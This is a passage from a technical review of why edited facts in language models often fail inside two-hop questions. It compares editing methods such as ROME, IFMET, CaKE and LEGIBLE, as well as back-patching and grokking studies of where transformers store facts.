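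For facts about people, the right answer's mean reciprocal rank (1 if it always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. So the layers make many facts about a person easier to read, as the account of early feed-forward recall predicts. But the probes don't show whether feed-forward layers or attention cause the improvement, or whether the model uses the information the probes find.

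Switching modules off still gives better evidence on that point, and the results differ between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The proofs are no reason to dismiss the large effects of early attention that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen, since attention weights can also store facts.

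## Why do newly edited facts often fail inside two-hop questions?

Suppose researchers edit a model so that it names Agatha Christie as the author of *Misery*. The model should then say "British" when asked for the nationality of *Misery*'s author, but edited models often fail to do this. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, which rewrites one feed-forward layer, and tested it on 3,000 MQuAKE cases. The model stated the new fact in 61.5% of cases but correctly answered only 12.5% of the multi-hop questions that depended on it. It correctly answered 17.8% of the two-hop questions.

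Models also fail many multi-hop questions before any edit, but they fail many more afterward. Zhang and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J answered 39.6% of a similar set of questions correctly using its original facts. They then edited it with PMET, a relative of ROME that changes several early feed-forward layers. The edited model gave the new answer to 11.2% of the questions, only slightly more than the 7.7% for which the unedited model had already given that answer.

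Researchers have proposed three explanations. The edit may miss deeper feed-forward layers that also supply the fact, leave the route between the two facts unchanged, or produce a bridge entity in a form that the second hop cannot use.

### Editing the first fact or the second

The two-hop prompt "The nationality of the author of *Misery* is" depends on two facts, that King wrote *Misery* and that he is American, but it names only the subject of the first. An edit could change the first fact by making Christie the author, or the second by making King Canadian. ROME and PMET attach a new fact to the hidden state at the last token of its subject, so an edit to King's nationality has no "King" token in this prompt at which it could take effect.

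Zhang and colleagues compared the two cases in GPT-J, using PMET to edit layers 3–8 and about 300 two-hop questions to test each case. The model answered 64.3% of the questions correctly after the first fact was edited, but only 2.9% after the second was edited. The two sets of questions were not very different in difficulty, since the unedited model answered 50.6% of the first set and 41.7% of the second correctly with its original facts.

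In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied ROME to one layer of GPT-J at a time, using 240 questions for edits to the first fact and 359 for edits to the second. The table shows how often the model gave the new fact when asked a reworded direct question, and how often it answered the two-hop question correctly.

| Layer edited (of 28) | First fact edited: direct question | First fact edited: two-hop question | Second fact edited: direct question | Second fact edited: two-hop question |
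|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

Edits to the first fact work best in early layers, while edits to the second work best in late ones. The contrast is sharper when two-hop scores are divided by direct-question scores, because late edits are less reliable even on direct questions. From layer 5 to layer 20, this ratio rises from 5% to 36% for edits to the second fact and falls from 31% to 10% for edits to the first. This is what we would expect if the model uses the second fact in later layers than the first, although even the best edit to the second fact succeeded on only about 36 of the 359 questions.

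Late edits are less reliable on direct questions, probably because they depend more on the wording. ROME's correction is strongest for inputs that resemble the one used to make the edit. He et al. compared the inputs that the same subject produces in an original and a reworded prompt, and found that their average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

Edits to the first fact can also fail after the model has found the new bridge entity, because a strong edit can make the model so likely to say the new name that it says it in place of the final answer. Asked for the nationality of the author of *Misery*, the model may answer "Agatha Christie". He and colleagues measured this effect by removing the first-hop answer from the model's output and counting how many more questions it then got right. In unedited GPT-J, the number of correct answers rose only from 121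 to 125. After an edit at layer 5, it rose from 85 to 121, so the bridge entity had been blocking 30% of the answers that were otherwise available. These counts don't match the accuracies in the table, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Editing deeper feed-forward layers

Zhang and colleagues argue that edits to the second fact fail because deeper feed-forward layers supply King's nationality when the model has to infer that the question refers to him. An edit to the early layers would then leave the old nationality in place for two-hop questions.

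Their method, IFMET, therefore edits GPT-J twice. The first edit uses an ordinary prompt, such as "The nationality of Stephen King is", and changes layers 3–8 at the last token of his name. The second uses a two-hop prompt that identifies him indirectly, such as "The nationality of the author of *Carrie* is", and changes layers 16–20 at the prompt's last token. They build the two-hop prompts from facts in Wikidata. Both edits use PMET to find and insert a vector that makes the model give the new answer.

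IFMET raised accuracy on MQuAKE-3K to 23.0%, from 11.2% with PMET. Accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4% when the edited facts came at the end of the chain, and from 12.1% to 20.2% when they came at the start. The paper's headline figures, 17.0% for PMET and 31.0% for IFMET, are higher because the model could write out its reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about recall within a single pass.

Zhang and colleagues changed or removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives the results for a subset of the data. The last column shows how many related facts the edit left intact.

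| Edits to GPT-J | Multi-hop questions answered | New fact preferred on direct prompt | Related facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET, early layers only | 15.9% | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| IFMET, both edits | 28.4% | 99.6% | 69.9% |
| Only the deeper edit | 23.1% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Both edits, but with the one-hop prompt in the deeper layers | 17.7% | 100% | 77.7% |
| Both edits, but with the two-hop prompt in early layers | 15.1% | 99.6% | 70.3% |

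The deeper edit accounts for most of the gain, but only when it uses a two-hop prompt. With a one-hop prompt, it adds less than two points. A second edit that uses a two-hop prompt in the early layers adds nothing. The pattern is the same in LLaMA-2-7B, where PMET scores 16.4% and IFMET scores 28.4%. Changing the second edit to a one-hop prompt in the deeper layers gives 19.4%, and changing it to a two-hop prompt in the early layers gives 15.3%.

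So if deeper feed-forward layers hold a second copy of King's nationality, changing that copy seems to require an input like the one a two-hop question produces. The model apparently represents King differently when it infers him from a description than when it reads his name. The result therefore concerns how the model represents the bridge entity as much as where it stores the second fact.

The prompts may also have given IFMET an unfair advantage, because the procedure for collecting facts from Wikidata does not exclude the first fact of the test question. If the test asks for the nationality of the author of *Misery*, the second edit could have linked "the author of *Misery*" directly to the new nationality. The model could then answer without identifying King or using a second copy of the fact. Two-hop prompts written by LLaMA-2-7B worked nearly as well (26.9%), but the same concern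 applies to them unless the researchers checked for overlap.

He et al. made edits to the second fact work better in two-hop questions without using any two-hop prompts. They made the ROME edit separately at layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20, then loaded all six edited layers into GPT-J together. Two-hop accuracy after edits to the second fact rose to 39.8%, compared with 10.0% for the best single layer. After edits to the first fact, it was 23.3%, lower than the 28.3% from layer 5 alone, perhaps because the extra copies of the edit made the model even more likely to stop at the bridge entity.

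This result seems to support storage at several depths, but the edited model was badly damaged. On a separate test with 100 edits, it still preferred the right answer for only 17.0% of related subjects, compared with 76.3% after an edit at layer 5 alone. Its text also became highly repetitive. A model that now tends to answer "Canadian" for anyone's nationality will answer "Canadian" for the author of *Misery* too, whether or not it has identified King. IFMET's side effects are much smaller, but some of its gains could also come from giving the new answer too broadly.

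### Training the route

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures to how the model connects the two facts. In this account, early layers find the bridge entity at the bridge position, middle layers carry it to the answer position together with the second relation, and later layers combine the two. An edit confined to a few layers may never take part in this process. ROME changes early layers, so its edits come too early for the second hop, while edits to late layers come too late for the first.

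They tested the account on unedited, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the answer position, they replaced the representation of the bridge entity with that of another entity. In a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, they replaced France with China and checked whether the answer became the renminbi. This worked in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen. Replacing the second relation, for example "currency" with "capital", worked in about 55% of cases in both models. In Gemma-3-4B-it, by contrast, changing the bridge entity at the last token rarely changed the answer, so the models or the intervention methods must differ in some important way.

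Yao and colleagues then looked at two-hop questions that the unedited models failed although they knew both facts. They split these into a first group, whose second hop the model could complete in some other two-hop question, and a second group, whose second hop it never completed. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the answer position in 60% of first-group cases in Llama and 64% in Qwen, but in only 18% and 19% of second-group cases. Copying the hidden state from the bridge position to the answer position usually helped the second group more, while copying a later hidden state back to an earlier layer at the same position helped the first group more. They conclude that in some failures the bridge entity never reaches the answer position, and in others it arrives too weakly.

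But routing may not explain all of the second group's failures. In some cases, there may have been no useful information for attention to carry. In Llama, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the bridge position in only 49% of these questions, compared with 63% of those the model answered correctly.

The CaKE editing method trains the model to use the new fact. If the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, the training text first states this in several ways. It then gives tasks that depend on the fact. In one, three people wear different colours and the model must name the country of "the person in green". In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must say which page mentions this person's country. CaKE applies LoRA to every layer, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them.

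The table shows accuracy on one version of MQuAKE. The single-fact figures cover every step of the chains. "LoRA" here means ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact without the additional tasks. The IFMET results come from Yao and colleagues' own implementation.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: single facts | Llama 3 8B: multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B: single facts | Qwen2.5-7B: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.4% | 15.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
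| AlphaEdit | 63.7% | 8.5% | 75.1% | 10.5% |
| IFMET | 75.3% | 36.5% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| LoRA | 64.7% | 24.6% | 36.5% | 25.9% |
| CaKE | 90.1% | 57.1% | 90.3% | 63.1% |

CaKE clearly does better in this comparison, but this does not show that it repaired a route. It changes attention and feed-forward layers throughout the network and gives the model far more text about the new fact. CaKE also did much better than ordinary LoRA on single facts, so part of its lead on multi-hop questions may come from the model learning the new fact more reliably.

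### Adapting only a traced circuit

MCircKE, the method in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, restricts training to the parts of the network that seem relevant to a particular chain of facts. It scores the connections between modules, as in Zhao and colleagues' study of GPT-2 Large, and keeps the strongest ones. It then trains LoRA additions only for the attention and feed-forward matrices that these connections join. The standard version uses the new single fact as training text, without CaKE's additional tasks. These are its results on multi-hop questions:

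| Model | LoRA | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 24.1% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.6% | 12.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 9.8% | 23.2% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 46.2% |

The lead over CaKE is large in the two GPT-2 models and small in GPT-J. In Qwen2.5-7B, even ROME did better than CaKE, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME in an instruction-tuned version of the same model. These differences suggest that the implementation and how the questions are asked matter at least as much as the choice of method, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence for any theory of how recall works.

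An ablation on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large gives more direct evidence about attention. Training every module gave 61.4% accuracy on single facts and 39.3% on multi-hop questions. Training the feed-forward layers alone gave nearly the same accuracy on single facts (58.9%) but much lower accuracy on multi-hop questions (26.0%). Training the traced circuit gave 73.2% on single facts and 67.7% on multi-hop questions, while training an equally large random set of connections gave 26.4% and 15.1%.

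Zhao and colleagues infer that changing what the feed-forward layers store is not enough unless the edit also changes the route. The comparison suggests that trainable attention modules help, but it includes no matching test in which only the attention modules change. The random set also performed so badly on single facts that its results are weak evidence about routing.

Zhao and colleagues also trace the circuit on a multi-hop prompt built from the original chain. To edit the author of *Misery*, MCircKE would start with a question such as the one about the author's nationality, so the edit draws on advance information about how the test will use the new fact. In practice, someone correcting a fact usually wouldn't know which other facts a later question will combine it with. The circuit may not be very selective either, since the 4,000 connections that Zhao and colleagues keep could involve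 a large share of the 2,916 modules that GPT-2 Large has by their definition.

After edits to the first fact, the logit lens ranked the new bridge entity 34th at the last layer in the typical case, compared with 1,072nd before. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that MCircKE integrates the new fact into the intermediate steps. However, the model should be choosing the final answer at the last layer, so a high rank there could equally mean that it has become more likely to give the bridge entity as its answer.

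### A bridge entity that the second hop can use

In the preprint *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Zhiyun Shi proposes that the routing still works after fine-tuning, but the model produces the wrong bridge entity. After an ordinary edit, the model can output "Christie" when asked who wrote *Misery*, but its hidden state at the end of "the author of *Misery*" may still represent King. Attention would then carry the old author to the rest of the question.

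Shi found that inserting an entity's hidden state at the end of its description helped Qwen2.5-7B most at layers 2–10. On 200 questions, this raised accuracy from 6% to at most 20%, compared with 34% when the prompt contained the entity's name. Llama 3 8B gained most at layers 0–10 and Qwen3-8B at layers 6–12.

Shi blocked attention to the bridge position in Qwen2.5-7B, starting at different layers. The model kept 86% of its correct answers when the block began at layer 22 of 28 and 99% when it began at layer 24, so it seems to finish using that position at around layer 24. Llama 3 8B finishes at about layer 18 of 32 and Qwen3-8B at layer 26. Together, the experiments suggest that the right entity has to be at the bridge position early enough for attention to use it and stay there until attention has finished.

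Yet blocking later tokens' attention to the bridge position from early layers onward removed only 40–48% of the correct answers. The rest may depend on information that attention moved in earlier layers, on other tokens in the description, or on a direct link between the first subject and the final answer. Attention to the bridge position in the blocked layers is therefore an important route to the answer, but not the only one.

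Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a second aim to ordinary fine-tuning. Let e be the hidden state that the unedited model has at the name "Agatha Christie" in the sentence "This is about Agatha Christie", and let h be the edited model's hidden state at the end of "the author of *Misery*". Both come from the layer where attention finishes using the bridge position, layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. The training tries to reduce

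L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

A further term, L_keep, measures how far the edit has moved the corresponding hidden states for three other subjects, such as other books. The full loss is

L = L_LM + w (L_read + L_keep)

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the new fact and w is 3. LEGIBLE uses no two-hop questions in training.

The main test uses 213 MQuAKE questions in which the edit changes the first fact and the model relies on its own knowledge for the second. An answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in a short output, for either of two wordings. The last column shows how often the layer 24 hidden state at the bridge position is closer to the new entity than to the old one. Before the edit, this was true 23% of the time.

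| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-hop questions correct | Closer to the new bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 37% |
| CaKE | 27% | 38% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 71% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 100% |

Despite its strong results elsewhere, CaKE does no better than fine-tuning here because of the mix of questions. In 241 of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B, the final answer is the new object itself, the text that training teaches the model to produce. Fine-tuning already gets 81–89% of such questions right across the three models. An average over all questions is therefore a poor measure of whether the model can use a new fact as an intermediate step.

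The 100% for LEGIBLE is less informative than it looks, because the method trains the hidden state to match the new entity at that same layer. Replacing hidden states in models edited by other methods gives better evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, when Shi inserted the correct entity at the bridge position and changed nothing else, accuracy on the sentence versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Across the three models, putting the old entity back after a LEGIBLE edit reduced accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

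These tests did not change the weights, so the edited models must still have been able to retrieve the second fact from the new bridge entity. But fine-tuning had somewhat weakened the second hop. With the correct entity inserted, unedited Qwen2.5-7B answered 68% of these questions, while the edited versions answered 54–55%. The other two models showed similar gaps.

The form of the inserted entity matters too. Shi repeated the training but changed the target to the vector that the output matrix uses to score the entity's name, rescaled to the same length. Accuracy was only 22–23% across the three models. Memory injection adds this kind of vector to the network, which may help explain why its gains are so modest. The result also suggests why the logit lens can miss the bridge entity. On 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, the lens almost never placed the author among its ten highest-scoring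 tokens at the end of the description, although the model could recall all of these facts.

LEGIBLE's 71% exceeds the 54% for the model's own facts, but the two figures involve different bridge entities and so different second facts. In an experiment that avoids this problem, Shi used LEGIBLE to teach Qwen2.5-7B first-hop facts that were already true, and accuracy on the original two-hop questions rose from 54% to 67%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 46%. The form of the bridge entity may therefore also limit two-hop recall in unedited models. These results come from one preprint. A stricter scoring rule lowers all the figures in the main comparison, to 50% for LEGIBLE, 35% for the model's own facts and about 15% for fine-tuning and CaKE.

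### What AlphaEdit changes

AlphaEdit is a useful comparison because it has no training target at the bridge position. Like ROME, it changes early feed-forward layers at the subject's name, but it restricts the change to directions that leave existing knowledge largely undisturbed. In Shi's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at the bridge position was closer to the new entity in an average of 68% of layers 2 to 24 with AlphaEdit, compared with 84% with LEGIBLE.

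An edit to early feed-forward layers can therefore change the bridge entity that later layers receive. On the 213 questions, AlphaEdit's accuracy was 53%, almost the same as the model's 54% with its original facts. This result supports, but doesn't prove, the view that early feed-forward layers at the subject supply the first fact. It also shows that the existing attention weights can carry a new first fact about as well as an old one.

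This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that edits fail unless they also change the route. The low multi-hop score after training only the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large may have another cause. Gradient training can make a model output "Agatha Christie" by changing its late layers, without making the early layers recall her at the end of "the author of *Misery*". The edit would then fail because of where and how training stored the fact, even if also changing attention can help. Zhao and colleagues did not report their ablation separately for edits to the first and second fact, so their result could also come mainly from edits to the second.

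AlphaEdit's results on all the two-hop cases show how much the position of the edited fact matters:

| Fact edited in Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 58% | 80% |
| Second only | 9% | 82% |
| Both | 10% | 85% |

Like PMET, AlphaEdit fails on edits to the second fact, whose subject the question never names. The form of the bridge entity cannot fully explain this failure, because the edit leaves King as the author and the unedited model could often use him as the bridge. Either the model looks up the second fact in layers the edit did not change, or its representation of King forms too late or differs too much from the one the edit attached the new fact to.

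LEGIBLE's high scores in the last two rows aren't conclusive, since ordinary fine-tuning also does well when the final answer is the new object. Fine-tuning on the new fact preserved only 42% of the answers about other subjects with the same relation, compared with 66% for LEGIBLE and 98% for AlphaEdit. Some of fine-tuning's success on edits to the second fact may therefore come from a general tendency to repeat the new answer.

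The depth and form explanations are compatible. Deeper feed-forward layers may supply King's nationality once the model has inferred him, and may respond only to the kind of representation that a two-hop question produces. That would explain why IFMET's gains require both a deeper edit and a two-hop prompt. Yao and colleagues' routing failures could also fit, because attention may be unable to carry a bridge entity in the wrong form effectively to the answer position.

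One could test whether an edit fails because the intermediate entity appears too late or because it is represented differently by giving Stephen King a new nationality with AlphaEdit, then inserting the hidden state for "Stephen King" at the end of "the author of *Misery*", either before or after the edited layers. If the model gave the new nationality with the earlier insertion but the old one with the later insertion, the entity's form would be the same in both cases, so only its late arrival could explain the failure. If the model gave the old nationality both times, it would probably be retrieving the second fact from somewhere the edit had not reached.

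## Must a fact be stored at two depths to serve both hops?

Edits to the second fact often fail in two-hop questions unless they reach deeper layers, possibly because a transformer runs each layer only once per pass. If the model identifies King only after the layers that store his nationality have run, it can't go back to them to retrieve it.

The table compares the one-hop prompt with the two-hop prompt in two hypothetical 12-layer models. The first model stores its facts only in feed-forward layers 3–5, and the second also has a copy of them in layers 9–11.

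| Layers | "The nationality of Stephen King is" | *Misery* prompt, one copy | *Misery* prompt, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Attention gathers the name at "King" | Attention gathers the title at its last token | As with one copy |
| 3–5 | Feed-forward layers recall the United States | Feed-forward layers recall King | As with one copy |
| 6–8 | Attention copies the country to "is" | Attention copies King to "is" | As with one copy |
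| 9–12 | The model outputs "United States" | No remaining layer holds King's nationality | Feed-forward layers recall the United States |

With one copy, the model answers both single-fact questions correctly but fails the combined one. A second copy is one way to fix this. The model could also send King back through layers 3–5, or link *Misery* directly to the United States and avoid the second lookup. Real models spread facts over more layers than in this example, so the problem may be less severe for them.

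### Sending a hidden state back to earlier layers

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation with a method they call back-patching. They record the hidden state at one position after a later layer, then run the same prompt again with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. If the early layers hold King's nationality, inserting a state that already represents King should let the model retrieve it.

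They tried back-patching on prompts that a model had answered incorrectly even though it could recall both facts. The table shows how often this produced the right answer.

| Model | Failed prompts | Repaired at bridge position | Repaired at answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
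| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

A prompt counts as repaired if any pair of a source layer and an earlier target layer gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. The layers that work can differ from prompt to prompt, and the experiment identifies them only by checking which pairs gave the right answer.

With so many attempts per prompt, luck could explain some of the repairs. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer and the attempts were independent, 496 attempts would repair 39% of prompts, close to the rate for LLaMA 2 7B. Attempts on the same prompt are far from independent, so luck probably explains much less than that. Inserting hidden states from unrelated prompts would measure its contribution. Choosing one pair of layers on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half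 would show how much of the gain is usable. The fixed pair that Li and colleagues tested in LLaMA 2 7B brought a much smaller gain than CREME did.

A repair that isn't due to chance could still have several causes. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the answer position worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as we would expect if the lower layers held a fact that the upper ones lacked. But the late hidden state may already favor the right answer, as the Patchscopes readings of failed prompts suggest, and a second pass through the layers may strengthen that preference. At the bridge position, the best source layers were the lower ones, where the model is still identifying the bridge entity. Those patches may help mainly by giving the model more layers for the first hop.

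The transfer between positions could also happen too early. Biran and colleagues looked for the first layer at which information from the bridge position reaches the end of the prompt. One of their tests blocked attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time. In LLaMA 3 8B, they detected the transfer at layer 10.2 on average in successful prompts, shortly after the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9. In failed prompts, they detected it at layer 7.5, but the entity became readable only at layer 11.9. Attention may therefore have read the bridge position before King was there. LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B show the same reversed order, but the criterion for detecting a transfer was looser for failed prompts, where any change in the generated text counted. A successful prompt had to lose its correct answer.

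Back-patching moves whole hidden states, so it can't show which modules hold the second fact. For indirect evidence, Biran and colleagues applied the logit lens to each module's output at the answer position and checked whether the top token was the one the model went on to produce. In successful prompts, this happened more often for feed-forward layers than for attention in all six models. In LLaMA 2 13B, for example, it happened in 68.5% of prompts for feed-forward layers and 28.8% for attention. Geva and colleagues had found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2. On average, though, these outputs first appeared several layers after the answer had become readable, so the feed-forward layers may have strengthened an answer that was already there.

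### Facts that never appear as a second hop

For a pretrained model, nobody knows exactly which facts the training text combined. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. Their main model has 8 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers.

The main experiment uses 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 random facts per entity, or 40,000 facts in total. In training, the model sees 5% of these, the isolated facts, only on their own. The other 95%, the practised facts, also appear in two-hop questions. A two-hop question consists of three tokens, the subject and the two relations, and the model must predict the answer. The tests use new questions that combine either two practised facts or two isolated ones.

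With 7.2 training questions for every practised fact, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps. At that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of the new questions about practised facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered nearly all of them, a delayed generalization that researchers call grokking. After 2 million steps, it had still not learned to answer questions about isolated facts.

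To see how the successful model works, Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with a form of causal tracing. They replaced one input token, such as the first relation, with another that changes the answer. They then copied a single hidden state from this altered run into the original run and checked whether the output changed. By layer 5, the position of the first relation holds the bridge entity, and the position of the second relation still holds that relation. The layers above combine the two into the answer. Early in training, the link from the bridge entity to the answer was very weak, which suggests that the model first memorized whole questions.

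They explain the late change by the number of facts each solution has to store. The 38,000 practised facts, with 7.2 questions each, give 273,600 two-hop questions. Memorizing these and the 40,000 single facts means storing 313,600 items. The two-step solution stores at most 78,000, with the 40,000 single facts in the lower layers and a second copy of up to 38,000 of them in the upper layers. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the smaller solution. Consistent with this, the change came sooner with stronger weight decay and with more questions per fact. At 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished learning its training data.

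The same argument explains the failures. Training doesn't push the model to copy a fact into the upper layers if that fact never serves as a second hop. The isolated facts would exist only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the second hop needs them. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the hidden states at layer 5 hold the right bridge entity and second relation in the failed questions too, so the failure must come later.

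A second task supports this explanation. The model learned to compare two entities, for example by age, including for isolated facts. Both entities are in the prompt, so the lower layers can look up both ages in parallel and the upper layers only have to compare them. One copy of each fact is enough because neither lookup has to wait for the other, as it does in the composition task.

Wang and colleagues inferred the second copy from the circuit and the pattern of failures, without searching the upper-layer weights for it. Their tracing also replaces whole hidden states, so it does not show whether attention or feed-forward weights store either copy.

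### Which hop fails

The questions that Wang and colleagues' model failed each combined two isolated facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses nearly the same data and an 8-layer model of the same width, but also tests questions with only one isolated fact. The table shows the results after 3.5 million training steps, and results for models that share weights between their lower and upper layers.

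| First fact | Second fact | Separate weights, invented facts | Shared weights, invented facts | Shared weights, Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | about 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | about 0% | 84% | 66% |

With separate weights, a fact that the model has never used in a two-hop question can serve as the first hop but not the second.

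The logit lens again shows a transition at layer 5. By then the bridge entity is strong at the first relation, and from layer 6 the answer rises at the second relation. To test whether the model uses the bridge entity, the researchers replaced the layer 5 state with one from a different single fact that has the same object. In the running example, this would replace the King found through *Misery* with the King found through *Carrie*. Early in training, the replacement usually stopped the model from giving the answer. Later the model still gave it, first when the replacement came from a practised fact and then when it came from an isolated one. Accuracy on new questions of the matching kind rose at about the same time. So the upper layers can use a bridge entity once its representation no longer depends on the fact that produced it.

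They also blocked attention from the second relation to the first. When the block covered layers 6–8, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The bridge entity therefore travels between the two positions after layer 5. They didn't run a corresponding test on feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't show which modules then turn the bridge entity into the answer.

They argue that training on single facts teaches the upper layers the wrong skill for two-hop questions. When the model sees "King, nationality", the lower layers already find the United States, so the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. As evidence, they fitted a linear function that predicts the final hidden state at the relation from the layer 5 state at the same position. The fit was clearly worse for two-hop questions than for single facts, which is unsurprising because at layer 5 the bridge entity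 is still at another position, where the function has no access to it. The nearly perfect fit for single facts is more useful, since it suggests that their recall is practically complete by layer 5.

This account is close to that of Wang and colleagues, because saying that the upper layers never learned to get from King to the United States is much the same as saying that they hold no copy of the fact.

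### Giving the upper layers the missing facts

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, teaching them those facts should repair the failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this by taking average layer 5 states for each entity and relation from practised questions. It paired these states to represent the isolated facts, fed the pairs into layer 6 and trained layers 6–8 to produce the right objects. Accuracy on two-hop questions about isolated facts improved substantially, although the training included no such questions. This is the most direct support so far for storage at two depths. However, the method supplied the facts in exactly the form in which the upper layers receive a bridge entity, so it corrected any mismatch in form as well as the missing copy.

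In another experiment, the researchers fed the ordinary input embeddings of entities and relations into layer 5 in each round of training and trained the upper four layers on all the single facts. The model then answered nearly all questions with a practised first fact and an isolated second one, but only about 4% of those with two isolated facts. When only the first fact was isolated, accuracy fell to about 6%, compared with over 80% after standard training. The second copy of the facts in the upper layers was enough when the first fact was practised, but the added training seems to have disrupted the bridge entities that isolated first facts produce.

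The researchers suspected that the model was learning the same facts in two conflicting forms. They removed the single facts from ordinary training and taught them separately to the lower and upper halves of the network. This raised accuracy to 15% with two isolated facts and 25% with only the first isolated, both well above the previous version's figures but still low.

Sharing weights is the neater solution. In the shared version of the 8-layer model, layers 5–8 use the same weights as layers 1–4, so a fact stored in the lower half, such as King's nationality, is also available in the upper half. Wang and colleagues had reported that a form of weight sharing improves composition of isolated facts. The results in the table above confirm this, although the exact figures depend on the set-up. Elsewhere, the same paper reports that the shared model scored about 80% with an isolated first fact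 and 60% with two isolated facts. Llama-style models scored lower with two isolated facts (54% on invented facts and 62% on Wikidata). Deeper models did better, while a 4-layer model reached only about 10%.

The shared model has fewer separate weights than the standard one, so lack of space can't explain the standard model's failures. But shared weights would not help if the upper half received King in a form that the lower half had never received. The researchers compared the bridge entity at layer 5 of a two-hop question with the same entity at layer 1 of a single-fact question. The average cosine similarity was −0.003 in the standard model and 0.81 in the shared one. Training with shared weights evidently led the model to represent an inferred King much like a named one.

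Standard pretrained models have separate weights in every layer, but they can still reuse the early layers by writing out the bridge entity's name. According to the paper, a model trained to do this on the same kind of data reaches nearly 100% accuracy, even with two isolated facts.

### Two-hop answers without a second lookup

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that a model can answer two-hop questions after training on single facts alone. Their training data contains first facts (*Misery*, author → King), second facts (King, nationality → United States) and, for every bridge entity, a pair that maps it to itself (King → King). They call the self-mapping pairs the identity bridge.

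Without identity pairs, nothing in the data links King as an output to King as an input. Lin and colleagues showed this in a GPT-2 model with two possible first relations. They took the hidden state from the end of "*Misery*, author" and inserted it in place of "King" in "King, nationality". The model completely failed to produce the country. With identity pairs in the training data, the models could answer two-hop questions without having seen any in training. When they removed or corrupted the pairs for some of the bridge entities, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of entities affected.

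This looks like evidence that a consistent representation of King is enough and that no second copy is necessary. But the model may not be performing two hops at all. Lin and colleagues found that a far simpler network succeeds too. It adds up the embeddings of the input tokens and multiplies the sum by an output matrix:

scores = (E_1 + E_2 + … + E_s) W_proj

They call it Emb-MLP, although this formula has no non-linear feed-forward step. It has one layer and treats all positions equally, so it can't look up King first and his nationality afterwards. Each input token just adds a fixed set of scores to the possible outputs. With invented numbers, the *Misery* question could work like this:

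| Input | Stephen King | Agatha Christie | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Misery* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| author | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| nationality | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| *Misery* + author | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *Misery* + author + nationality | −1 | −3 | 4 | 3 |

The relations only determine whether the output is a person or a country. The choice of country depends entirely on a direct link between *Misery* and the United States, and no training example contains that link.

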